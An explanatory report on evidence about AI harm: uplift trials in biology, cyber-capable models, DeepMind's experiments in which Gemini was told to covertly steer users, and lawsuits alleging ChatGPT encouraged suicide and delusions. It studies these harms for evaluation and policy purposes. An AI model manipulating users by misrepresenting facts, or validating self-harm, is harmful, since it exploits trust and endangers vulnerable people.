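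The number of bombings in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, according to an FBI survey. The US Department of Justice had no data on what share of the increase, if any, was due to the availability of bomb-making instructions. It still expected published instructions to play a significant role in future attacks. That is a reasonable prediction about what attackers will read, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks would fail or never happen without those instructions.

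### Rice v. Paladin

American courts have treated instructions differently from depictions. The best-known example concerns *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by a mail-order company called Paladin Press. In 1993 Lawrence Horn hired James Perry to murder his former wife and their disabled eight-year-old son, so that Horn would inherit the boy's $2 million injury settlement. Perry, who owned a copy of the manual, killed both of them and the boy's nurse. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

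Paladin wanted the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds before trial. For that purpose, it accepted that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted Perry. The trial court agreed that the First Amendment barred the claim, but an appeals court reversed the decision in November 1997.

In the appeals court's opinion in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, Luttig (1997) reasons that the Constitution protects people who argue for lawbreaking in the abstract, but not people who intentionally help someone commit a crime by explaining how to do it. On this view, detailed instructions for murder could lose protection without meeting the separate legal test for incitement. He lists more than a dozen of the book's instructions that Perry followed, from finding a client to concealing the crime.

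Broadcasters and newspapers had warned that the ruling would expose them to a lawsuit whenever someone copied a crime from a film or a news report. Luttig answered that a film-maker who depicts a murder almost never intends to help anyone commit one, and that the film has an obvious lawful purpose. He said news reports could never make a publisher liable in this way, however explicit they were. He also doubted that most publishers of ordinary manuals faced much risk, because foreseeing that someone might misuse a book would not be enough to make them liable.

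The court sent the case to trial without finding Paladin liable, but the case never reached a jury. Paladin's insurer decided not to risk a verdict, and Paladin withdrew the book, according to *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case*, an account from the publishers' trade association IBPA.

The ruling is a poor guide to how much harm instructions cause. It depended on Paladin's admitted intention and the book's lack of any plausible lawful use, so nobody had to estimate whether the victims would have lived if Perry had never read it. The many matching details are strong evidence that he followed the book, and better evidence of influence than a copy of Doom in a killer's bedroom. But he had agreed to kill for money and might have done so without a manual.

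The book also did more than supply the means. It addressed the reader directly, mocked his hesitation and assured him that he would feel no guilt. Luttig thought a jury could reasonably find that it had encouraged Perry as well as instructed him.

Paladin's admissions also make the case hard to apply to AI models. A developer whose chatbot explains a crime will rarely have meant it to, and nearly all of the chatbot's other uses are lawful. A later federal law is more relevant because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains, it prohibits teaching someone to make a bomb while intending that the information be used for a violent federal crime or knowing that the recipient plans such a crime. A mail-order publisher seldom learns what a buyer is planning, but a chatbot's user may type it in. This raises the new question of whether the developer "knows" about the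 plan if no employee has read the conversation.

### The argument from violent games

The argument that AI model outputs will have little effect because violent games had little effect depends on several uncertain premises.

One premise is that violent games had little effect. The longitudinal studies support this for everyday aggression, where the average correlation is probably below .10 and may reflect no effect. They do not establish it for serious violence, which hardly any of them could measure. Even a low correlation would not show that the effect was small, since polio vaccination had a tiny correlation with polio, a rare disease that it often prevented.

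The argument also assumes that games are typical of media. Research on celebrity suicide suggests otherwise, since news reports appear to have affected how many people died by suicide. Suicide may be a special case because the reports reach people who are already in crisis, but some people who talk to chatbots are in crisis too.

The comparison between games and model outputs fails most clearly in its premise that both influence people in the same way. When a chatbot writes a violent story, the comparison is fairly close, and the research on games is a sensible starting point. The comparison does not hold when the chatbot corrects a would-be thief's program, because the games research measured whether ordinary players became more aggressive, and the thief already wants to steal. Even proof that games have no effect on anyone's behaviour would not be evidence against this kind of harm.

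The conclusion might still be correct if the thief could easily find the same correction elsewhere, because the model would then add little. Showing this would require experiments that compare people who have a model with people who have other resources, and studies of games cannot replace those experiments.

### When instructions are not enough

Instructions increase harm only if a lack of instructions was holding someone back, and often the obstacle is something else. People who worry about AI models sometimes overlook this and treat any actionable output as dangerous.

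Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. By 1997, books that claimed to explain their design had been on sale for years, but the Justice Department knew of no one who had used published information to build a device that produced a nuclear explosion. It knew of about 117 threats to detonate one since 1970. About half included sketches or phrases from public sources, including thrillers. The published information helped people write more convincing threats, but it could not supply the nuclear material needed to carry them out.

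Skill can also limit a reader who has correct instructions, since they may lack practised hands or the judgement to notice that a step has gone wrong. When someone in an online group asked for the recipe for a military explosive, the person who posted one warned that probably no one could make it in a kitchen.

Most readers of dangerous information do no harm with it because they do not want to hurt anyone. The Justice Department's list of publications useful to bombers includes a road-building guide and a 1918 booklet on clearing rocks from farmland. Nearly everyone who read them wanted to build a road or clear a field. Counting the people who received dangerous information therefore greatly overstates how many were likely to misuse it.

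Instructions can still be harmful despite these limits. In the early 1990s, four members of a tax protest group in Minnesota learned from a mail-order pamphlet how to make a deadly poison, and they were discussing which officials to attack when the FBI arrested them. Unlike a pamphlet, a model can make up for some missing skill by answering follow-up questions, although it cannot supply guarded materials. The man who wants his neighbours' passwords already has the intent and a computer, so he may lack only a working explanation.

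## Uplift, or what a model adds to what people can already do

To measure uplift directly, researchers would have to watch a man who wants his neighbours' passwords try to get them both with a model and, in the same circumstances, without one. They can't observe both outcomes for the same man, so they give a model to one group of people, withhold it from another, and set both groups the same task.

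### Choosing the comparison

Organisations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND counts any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute is concerned with people who want to do real harm. OpenAI has used the word for changes in a model's own performance from one version to the next. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the ability to cause harm that a user gains from a model beyond what conventional tools already allow.

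Uplift differs from capability, which is what a model can do by itself. A model that can write a working password-stealing program gives no uplift to a professional thief who already owns a better one, or to a beginner who can't get the program to run.

Uplift also differs from marginal risk across society, which is the change in total expected harm when a developer releases a model. Marginal risk depends on how many people want to steal passwords, whether a rival's model would have helped them just as much, and whether software companies use the new model to repair the weaknesses that thieves exploit. With enough of these repairs, password theft could become rarer even if the model gives one thief a great deal of uplift.

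Harm is what people actually lose. With robbery, for example, they lose nothing unless somebody tries to rob them. Uplift enters the formula for expected harm only as the risk ratio.

The comparison group needs ordinary internet access because people who plan crimes have it. Compared with having no source of information, even a library card would seem to provide enormous uplift. In an early classroom exercise, chatbots gave non-scientists biological information that could be misused. Gupta and colleagues point out that the exercise had no control group, so it could not show whether a search engine would have served the students just as well.

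Ordinary internet access is becoming harder to define because search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. Researchers who want to know what models add have to block these summaries. But a developer deciding whether to release a new model also needs to compare it with the older models people already use.

Comparing each model only with its predecessor would be misleading. If five releases in a row each raised the success rate by 20%, each would look like a minor step, but together they would multiply the rate by about 2.5. A developer therefore also needs to compare each model with a fixed baseline.

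### Person alone, model alone and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include people working with ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Their uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by the performance of people without it. Their synergy ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of the people alone or the model alone, whichever is better.

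Suppose 10% of beginners complete a task with a search engine, 40% complete it with a model, and the model completes it 60% of the time by itself. The uplift ratio is 4 (40/10), but the synergy ratio is only 0.67 (40/60), so the beginners did worse than if they had copied the model's answer. Researchers who didn't test the model alone would miss this, and wouldn't know that uplift could rise to 6 as soon as users learned to interfere less.

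The uplift ratio becomes infinite if nobody in the comparison group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has enabled something previously impossible, which calls for the closest scrutiny. But in a small study, an infinite ratio may arise by chance even if the model doesn't help. If 6.6% of people succeed at a task with or without a model, a study with ten people in each group has about a 25% chance of recording at least one success with the model and none without it.

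*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports results for all three conditions. The researchers, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and computer tasks from eight sets. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computer tasks either with models or without them. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

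Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure. The risk ratio, which compares the accuracy rates directly, is about three and a half. The effect is still large, and chance is not a plausible explanation given the confidence interval, although only ten people answered most of the question sets.

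Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a test of molecular biology, novices with models scored 25% and a model alone scored 49%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 28% on it, while the best model alone scored 21%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps on open-ended questions. However, a few participants found the exam's questions posted online, so some of the advantage may have come from the search engine.

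Novices did no better with models on one virology task, scoring 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant the paper that explained the central method, and they suspect that participants therefore didn't need a model to find it. The evidence is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help, but it suggests that uplift can depend on whether the comparison group already has the right document.

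Models made the novices more confident as well as more accurate. When participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, those with models scored about 45%, compared with 35% for those without. Even with a model, then, novices who felt completely sure were usually wrong, and that misplaced confidence might lead them to waste weeks in a laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

A test score is far removed from actual harm, so the next question is whether the advantage carries over to laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025.

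The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Everyone took a four-hour course in using models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

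Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to find their own methods and pick suitable materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could read online forums but not post questions, send email or use messaging apps.

The trial had five tasks, three of which formed the core of a process for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and could not reproduce itself. The assessors did not know which group had produced a sample. The researchers had registered in advance that their main outcome would be the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. The individual rates below come from Active Site's own summary of the trial.

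| Task | Core task? | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | No | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | Yes | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA | Yes | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | Yes | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring the amount of genetic material | No | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without them completed the core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If two more people with models had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2, so it means very little that the ratio fell below 1.

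The largest difference was in growing cells, where the p-value was .059. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without, with a p-value of .025. Both p-values come from a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. The second comparison also leaves out people who dropped out, which can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. Still, people with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts, so models may well have helped with this task.

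Participants' behaviour suggests why models did not help more. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. A video can show how healthy cells look or how to hold an instrument, which is hard to convey in text. When assembling DNA, participants with models requested materials sooner than the others, but they were no more likely to request the right ones. The models often supplied incorrect genetic sequences, which a novice is unlikely to notice.

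### Signs of a modest benefit

Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that access to AI models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and about an 86% chance that it is above 1. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32.

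They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into smaller steps. People with models had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step in assembling DNA. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent tests would give, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four. A few capable people in one group can therefore raise its rate at every step. When Hong and colleagues accounted for the order of the steps, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

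These analyses suggest a modest benefit, but they cannot replace the main result. The researchers chose to pool the tasks after seeing how few people had finished, which gave them some of the freedom that has caused so much trouble in research on violent games. They label the pooled analysis as post hoc and report the registered outcome first, so readers can judge each accordingly. The two results are compatible, because an increase of 1.42 times is well inside the interval around 0.79. The later analyses are a good reason to register progress through the steps as an outcome in the next trial.

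### Why the result surprised forecasters

Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. In an essay for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's organisers writes that the result surprised most of them and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

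The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed with models. They predicted 27%, but only 5.2% succeeded, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 13%. The trial is much weaker evidence that they were wrong about the ratio. They expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the confidence interval for the observed ratio extends to 2.62.

The forecasters expected models to raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, while the trial's interval runs from a decrease of roughly 9 points to an increase of 6. Expected harm depends on this difference, because doubling a very low success rate produces few additional successes. The trial is therefore fairly reassuring about how many more novices could complete such work in eight weeks with a mid-2025 model, but not about whether the model multiplies their chances.

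### How many people a trial needs

Suppose models doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a true difference of 6.6 percentage points. With 76 or 77 people in each group, the standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves a result from the true value, would be about 4.8 points. The true difference would then be about 1.4 times the standard error, but researchers need it to be about 2.8 times to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

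They would have to halve the standard error, which takes about four times as many people because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The exact calculation gives about 320 people per group. Testing only for improvement, as Hong and colleagues did, requires somewhat fewer, so roughly 300 is a fair estimate.

Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which at these low rates is slightly less than a doubling of the success rate. The null result therefore cannot exclude an effect of that size.

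The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The table shows how strongly the required number of people depends on the success rate without models, assuming an ordinary two-sided test and an 80% chance of detection.

| Success rate without a model | Success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
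|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 80 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 100 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 320 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |

Whether a trial is large enough also depends on the smallest effect of interest. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of an effect that should concern safety researchers. The Active Site trial was easily large enough to detect an increase of that size, and its interval excludes one. But a fivefold threshold is hard to defend for the worst harms, since a model that quadrupled the chance of starting an epidemic would fall below it.

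Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting the effect of interest, because overlooking a dangerous model could do far more harm than a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines* is stricter about false alarms, recommending a p-value below .005 before researchers announce a new causal effect. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, either standard would raise the number of people needed per group to over 500, and both together would raise it to about 800.

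Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers whose result is not significant to test whether the effect lies within a range fixed in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference". That would prevent a developer from passing a safety test by recruiting too few people. It would also have let Active Site state plainly that it had excluded a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

### The pilot at Los Alamos

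A much smaller trial shows how little we can learn from a few participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. None had experience of such work. Five used only the internet, and the other five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

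On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, who didn't have it. A gap at least that large in the model's favour would arise by chance about one time in four. The paper gives totals after a second attempt of four with the model and three without it, but its description of the second attempts implies only two without it. That one-person discrepancy is half of the apparent effect. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the groups' results more alike.

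Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of statistical power, because people vary too much and the work is too hard to measure. Description can capture problems that a success rate would miss. In early tests, they saw a version of ChatGPT that could handle images and sound repeatedly tell people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button.

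Describing how people use a model can explain how it helps or misleads them, but it cannot show whether they would have done as well without it. Anyone who wants to use uplift trials to justify releasing or restricting a model needs enough participants to answer that question.

They also recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without a model, so that there is room for the success rate to rise. This works if the model helps a great deal, but if it helps only a little, almost nobody succeeds in either group, as happened with Active Site's core tasks. A sequence of steps of varying difficulty is safer, and Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting participants start each step afresh even if they failed the one before.

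### Plans for an attack

Researchers can also ask participants to plan an attack and have experts judge the plans, so that nobody has to carry out any part of one. RAND's 2024 study did this and found no significant difference between plans made with and without a model. That study and OpenAI's from the same year are now mainly of historical interest. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues is far larger and separates two ways a model might help.

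In each of the four weapon categories, one group planned without the model, and another planned with it from the start. Gupta and colleagues call the difference between their plans generative uplift. A third group planned without the model on the first day and revised its plans with the model on the second. The improvement is revisionist uplift. The experts did not know which plans had involved the model.

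The study counts uplift as material only if the improvement is large enough in both comparisons, and only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet in every category, experts judged the model's instructions to be at expert level or better for at least 19% of the assisted plans. The share was 69% for chemical weapons and 68% for radiological weapons, so the model was about equally good at instructing people in both fields, but its instructions improved on public sources by the required margin only for radiological weapons. An expert who rated only the instructions would have missed that difference.

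No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so some of the improvement counted as revisionist uplift could have come from a night's sleep and another day's work. The generative comparison does not have this problem, so requiring uplift on both measures gives some protection against mistaking extra time for uplift. However, the experts were still estimating whether plans would work. Such estimates can be wrong, as in the Active Site trial, where specialists greatly overestimated what novices could do in a laboratory.

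### Objections to the laboratory evidence

Critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices are the wrong people to study. A trained biologist may need a model to supply only one missing piece of knowledge, while a novice needs nearly everything. Past attackers have included scientists, such as those in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and killed people with nerve gas. Experts would probably also learn to exploit a new model sooner, so anyone waiting for novices to succeed could notice the danger late.

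Novices far outnumber experts, but a model can still add more successful attacks among experts. Suppose 1,000 novices and one expert attempt the same attack, and a model doubles everyone's chances. If each novice's chance rises from 0.001% to 0.002%, the model adds 0.01 expected successes among the novices. If the expert's chance rises from 5% to 10%, it adds 0.05, five times as many. Novices would matter more if the attack were easier. Researchers therefore need trials with both groups. Trials with experts will be harder, according to the essay for METR, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in original research is difficult to define.

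Another objection is that the participants got too little out of the models. Forty per cent of those who had models never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the mistake. Zhang's study also supports this objection, because some novices in it did worse than the models alone. A determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well, while the trial's participants had a four-hour course and could not study the tasks at home.

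In Active Site's data, people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This doesn't settle whether heavier use would have helped, because people who were struggling may have asked the models for more help. To find out, researchers would need to assign some participants at random to much more thorough training.

The trial may also have exaggerated uplift in some ways. Participants without models could not email a biologist or ask a question on a forum, as someone outside the trial could, and a chatbot is partly a substitute for such help. Both groups received a working laboratory and materials. An attacker would first have to obtain these, and the trial did not test whether models help people get them.

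The trial's most serious limitation is that the models it tested are old. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The result is still a useful baseline for what novices can do with the internet, but it is not a reason to feel reassured about current models.

Running a new trial for every release would be slow, though not unusually expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, one of the biology tests in Zhang's study. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to fit a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, but there are too few large trials to do this reliably. Participants in the Zhang and Active Site studies used models of about the same generation, yet the benefit was large on Zhang's written tasks and modest at most in Active Site's laboratory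 work. A formula fitted to written tasks could therefore badly overestimate uplift in practical work.

### Biology tests of the models of late 2026

Developers now report results for much more capable models. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 showed notable uplift in plans for acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

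In November 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable, which anyone can use, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while approved organisations can apply for access to Mythos. The uplift Fable gives an ordinary user therefore depends on both what the model can do and how well the safeguards work.

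*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes biology results from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests. Teams that included experts worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

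These figures suggest large time savings, but they rest on opinions about how the work would have gone without the model. The Active Site trial gives a reason to distrust such opinions. As the weeks passed, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Experts may judge better than novices, but checking their estimates would require giving the same task to similar teams without the model.

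The quality of the work also matters. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the card describes subtle, pervasive failures of judgement, such as overestimating how new a minor variation was. Saving 13 days on a plan that would probably fail helps an attacker only if they use the time to make a better one. Anthropic decided the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that it is unclear what result would have crossed it.

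A single uplift figure can hide differences between skilled and unskilled people. Anthropic considered the two groups separately when it assessed another 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5. It considers the model's uplift limited for people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons, but is uncertain how much the model might speed up those who already have expertise.

OpenAI's published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, also released in November 2026, put more weight on what the model does alone. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes three of them:

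- predicting whether 21 unpublished experiments would support the hypotheses behind them
- inventing new methods for prediction problems in computational biology
- carrying out laboratory work in a simulation, using harmless organisms

All three tests measure capability. Good predictions could save a researcher from running useless experiments, but the tests do not measure how much better a person would do with the model than without it. A simulation also leaves out the manual skills that Active Site's novices struggled with.

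SecureBio tested the model independently before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes it as highly capable, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct leap. The testers found that an early version, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, which is a valuable fix, although a refusal rate doesn't measure uplift either.

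### Cybersecurity, where the model can do the work

For a computer attack, the model-alone condition can come much closer to the real act. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same cybersecurity rating and a lower rating, High, for biology and chemistry.

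Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test and 42.4% on another test, ExploitGym. These scores again measure the model's performance, not its users'. A perfect score also means ExploitBench can no longer distinguish this model from a better one.

In this field, though, capability is a better guide to uplift than it is in biology. A novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells, however good the advice, but the man who wants his neighbours' passwords could hand the whole job to a model that works unaided, and his own lack of skill would hardly matter. If he could have done almost nothing without the model, his uplift would nearly equal its capability.

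That reasoning applies only if he can get the model to do it. Android Central reports that OpenAI blocked the creation of exploits for ordinary users when it released GPT-6 Astra. The test scores therefore indicate what he could gain by getting past the safeguards or obtaining a similar model without them. To measure what he would gain from the released product, researchers would instead have to give it to some people like him and a search engine to others, then count how many in each group broke into a test system.

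## Incitement, or whether a model's words lead people to do harm

An uplift trial assumes that the user already intends harm, such as stealing his neighbours' passwords. A claim of incitement is that a model's words led someone to form such an intention or to act on it. Researchers cannot ethically provoke real violence, so the evidence comes from experiments on much milder decisions, the chat logs of people who came to harm, and counts of distressed users.

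### Persuading, encouraging, validating and inciting

People who say that a chatbot drove someone to violence may be making different claims. The table applies these claims to the woman who attacks her former colleague after a month of conversations with a chatbot.

| Kind of influence | What the chatbot does | What must be true if it caused the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Convinces her that he ruined her career | She would not otherwise have believed it, and she attacked him because she did |
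| Encouragement | Urges her to make him pay | She was undecided and would have held back without the push |
| Validation | Agrees that he deserves it when she announces her plan | Doubts or objections would have stopped her |
| Incitement in the legal sense | Urges her to attack him tonight | Nothing, because the legal test does not require an attack |

Persuasion, encouragement and validation can each amount to incitement in the broad sense, if a user would not otherwise have attempted an attack. Validation is the hardest to assess because the chatbot adds no new idea. Its effect depends on what the user would have heard instead. If she would otherwise have told her sister, who would have talked her out of it, the chatbot's agreement could have led to the attack. The agreement may have changed nothing if she would have told nobody.

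The American legal test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed Ohio's conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. A state can therefore punish a speaker even if the crowd goes home peacefully, but a murder committed by a listener a year later would not by itself justify punishment.

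Chatbots fit this test badly. A developer rarely intends an attack, and it is unclear whether a court could attribute an intention to a model. Months of sympathetic conversation may never include a call for imminent action. Suicide is generally not a crime in the United States, so encouraging it is not obviously a call to lawless action. People who sue developers tend to rely on other grounds, such as negligence. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of them, alleges negligence against OpenAI. A ruling that a chatbot's words were not incitement would therefore be weak evidence about whether they caused a death.

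### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

Persuasion is the easiest of these influences to test. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, report nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that works by getting around a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. They separately measured how often the model tried to manipulate people and how often people changed their minds.

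The experiments covered public policy, investment and food supplements. In an investment experiment, participants believed they were testing a new financial platform. They divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then learned more about the funds and divided the money again. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments for one fund. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, without knowing that the researchers had instructed it to move them towards one fund. In half of these conversations the researchers also told the model to use manipulative tactics, and in the rest they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

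Participants could then act on their choice at a small cost, by putting a real bonus of about a dollar into their investment strategy, donating part of a bonus to a campaign group, or giving up part of one for a trial of a supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the funds, campaign groups and supplements were fictitious. The percentages below come from the counts in the paper. The rows about changing sides include only people who had started on the other side.

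| Outcome | One-sided cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the other fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched to the other supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

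The model changed beliefs more than behaviour. The largest effect was on people who already preferred the fund that the model favoured. Among them, 49% of those who talked to the manipulative model moved much further towards the fund, compared with 17% of those who read cards. Akbulut and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 4.76, but the share of people who moved was only about three times as large. Differences in donations and in paying for supplements were small enough that they could be due to chance.

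More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy experiments, the researchers checked the model's replies for eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. Yet the two versions changed the minds of similar numbers of people. Across all three subjects, the two versions differed significantly on three of twelve outcomes, all of them beliefs.

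People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to where it maligned some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have used fear more when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little. Another language model counted the tactics, and it was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of difficult ones. Random mistakes in the counts would make any real connection between tactics and influence look weaker than it is.

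The comparison with cards also doesn't show why the model was more persuasive. Every chatbot that people talked to had a hidden goal, so the advantage may come from conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that discussing the funds may have helped people engage with technical details that they skimmed on the cards. Persuading people in this way would hardly count as manipulation.

These outcomes are very different from violence or self-harm. Signing a petition after five exchanges does not require someone to overcome a fear of prison, affection for a victim or the wish to stay alive. The experiments did not cover companionship, romance or mental health, where many of the alleged harms arose, and they did not follow anyone for months. The results for India also differed significantly from those for Britain or America in 22 of 24 comparisons. If a conversation about investments does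 not have the same effect in Britain and India, we should not expect these results to predict whether a conversation will lead to murder.

### The lawsuits and what the logs contain

Most evidence about serious harm comes from court cases. On 1 December 2026, Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in California. One plaintiff is a Lebanese father whose son died by suicide. Another, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). In June 2026, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI in an American court over her daughter's death (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026).

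Governments have sued too. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida did so in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October. The eight states mention violence, suicide and delusions, but their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A state might prove that charge without showing that ChatGPT caused any particular death. *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, lists other official actions, including a federal inquiry that began in September 2025 into how Meta, OpenAI, Google's parent company and others test the safety of companion chatbots.

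Both sides can use the same chat log as evidence, as in the suit over Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. He had begun using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. In their complaint, his parents count 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, about six times as many as Adam made. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide for years before using it, and that he had broken its terms of use.

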